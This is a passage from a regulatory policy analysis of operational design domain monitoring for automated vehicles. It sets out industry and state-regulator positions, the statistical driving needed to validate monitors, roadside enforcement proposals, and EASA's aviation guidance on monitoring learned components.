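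The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, also wants objective terms, partly because US law requires them in federal safety standards and manufacturers need to know whether they comply. But it opposes fixing the terms too early, citing a 2025 NHTSA statement that the data and methods for such standards do not yet exist. It also objects to official review of safety cases before deployment, arguing that no authority has the technical capacity to review them in the depth envisaged in the GTR.

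A single error limit would not suit all ODD attributes, because a 1% error is normal for a speedometer but rain sensors cannot achieve it. A fixed fog test would also encourage developers to tune the monitor to the test chamber's artificial fog and lighting.

Proving a low miss rate also takes a lot of driving. If fog takes a vehicle outside its operational design domain once per 1,000 hours, collecting the 299 exits needed to show a miss rate below 1% takes about 300,000 hours. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take about three million hours. A developer can reduce the driving needed by sending test cars to foggy places, or by combining simulation, chamber tests and road data, but an assessor then has to judge whether the combined evidence is convincing, which is the best argument for a safety case.

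The weakness of a safety case is that the manufacturer chooses both the target and the evidence. The Alliance replies that manufacturers already have a reason to define the ODD precisely, because a loose definition gives them more conditions to validate. That incentive works only if somebody checks the validation. Otherwise, manufacturers can save money by leaving ice out of the specification.

Regulation No. 157 requires the manufacturer to declare a detection range, sets a minimum and has the authority test it. As a workable compromise, a regulator could similarly require a declared miss rate, false-alarm rate and delay for each weather limit, with the delay measured from when a reference instrument records that the limit has been crossed. This would close the gap left by the wording "upon detection". It is practical for visibility and rainfall, which good instruments can measure. Ordinary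 on-board sensors cannot detect ice far ahead or measure water depth with useful accuracy, so for these conditions the rule would have to require another safeguard, such as a closed route.

### Enforcement on the road

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026), which represents the state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supports performance-based rules but wants them strengthened so that vehicles operate only within their validated limits. A police officer who meets a driverless car in fog cannot tell whether its ODD permits fog. AAMVA suggests a standard way to show that an ADS is engaged and inside its ODD. It also suggests an international database of vehicles that repeatedly leave their ODD, and penalties that rise from a notice to the manufacturer to temporary restrictions on operation.

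The database and the graduated penalties would give authorities a way to act against a fleet that keeps driving in excluded weather, without waiting for a crash. The indicator would be less useful because the domain monitor would have to control it. If the monitor failed to detect that the car had left its domain, the lamp would still show "inside", and this is the case an officer needs to catch. Japan has proposed a simpler marker lamp that shows only whether the car is driving itself. An officer who sees that it is could then compare the weather with the published ODD, provided a person at the roadside can judge the published limits.

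Consumer Reports asks for crash reports that record whether the ADS was outside its ODD, whether it requested a takeover, and whether it began a fallback, together with the miles driven. The mileage is essential because crash reports alone do not include ODD exits that ended safely. The Alliance warns that reporting could be duplicated and that internal safety analyses could be used against manufacturers in US courts. Confidential treatment could partly address the second concern, but it would leave less information public.

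### Aviation guidance for learned components

Unlike the road rules, European aviation guidance applies monitoring to the learned component as well as to the whole system. In its concept paper on machine learning (issue 2, 2024), EASA asks developers to design systems that check whether the component's inputs lie within the boundaries where its performance is assured. The check covers the permitted range of each input and its distribution.

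In aviation, the allowed miss rate for such a monitor depends on the severity of the failure, and the guidance gives no single rate for all of them. For large aeroplanes, a failure that could cause a catastrophe must be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours, and a hazardous failure must be rarer than about once in ten million. If a learned component makes a hazardous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor is the only other protection, the monitor may miss at most one such error in 10,000.

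This gives an assessor a number to check without prescribing a sensor or an algorithm. It also makes explicit the assumption that the figure of one in 10,000 holds among cases where the component has already failed. Road regulators could use the same method, but they would first have to agree how often each kind of harm may occur. EASA's paper covers only systems that assist people or work alongside them, so even in aviation nobody has yet applied it to a machine that operates without human supervision.
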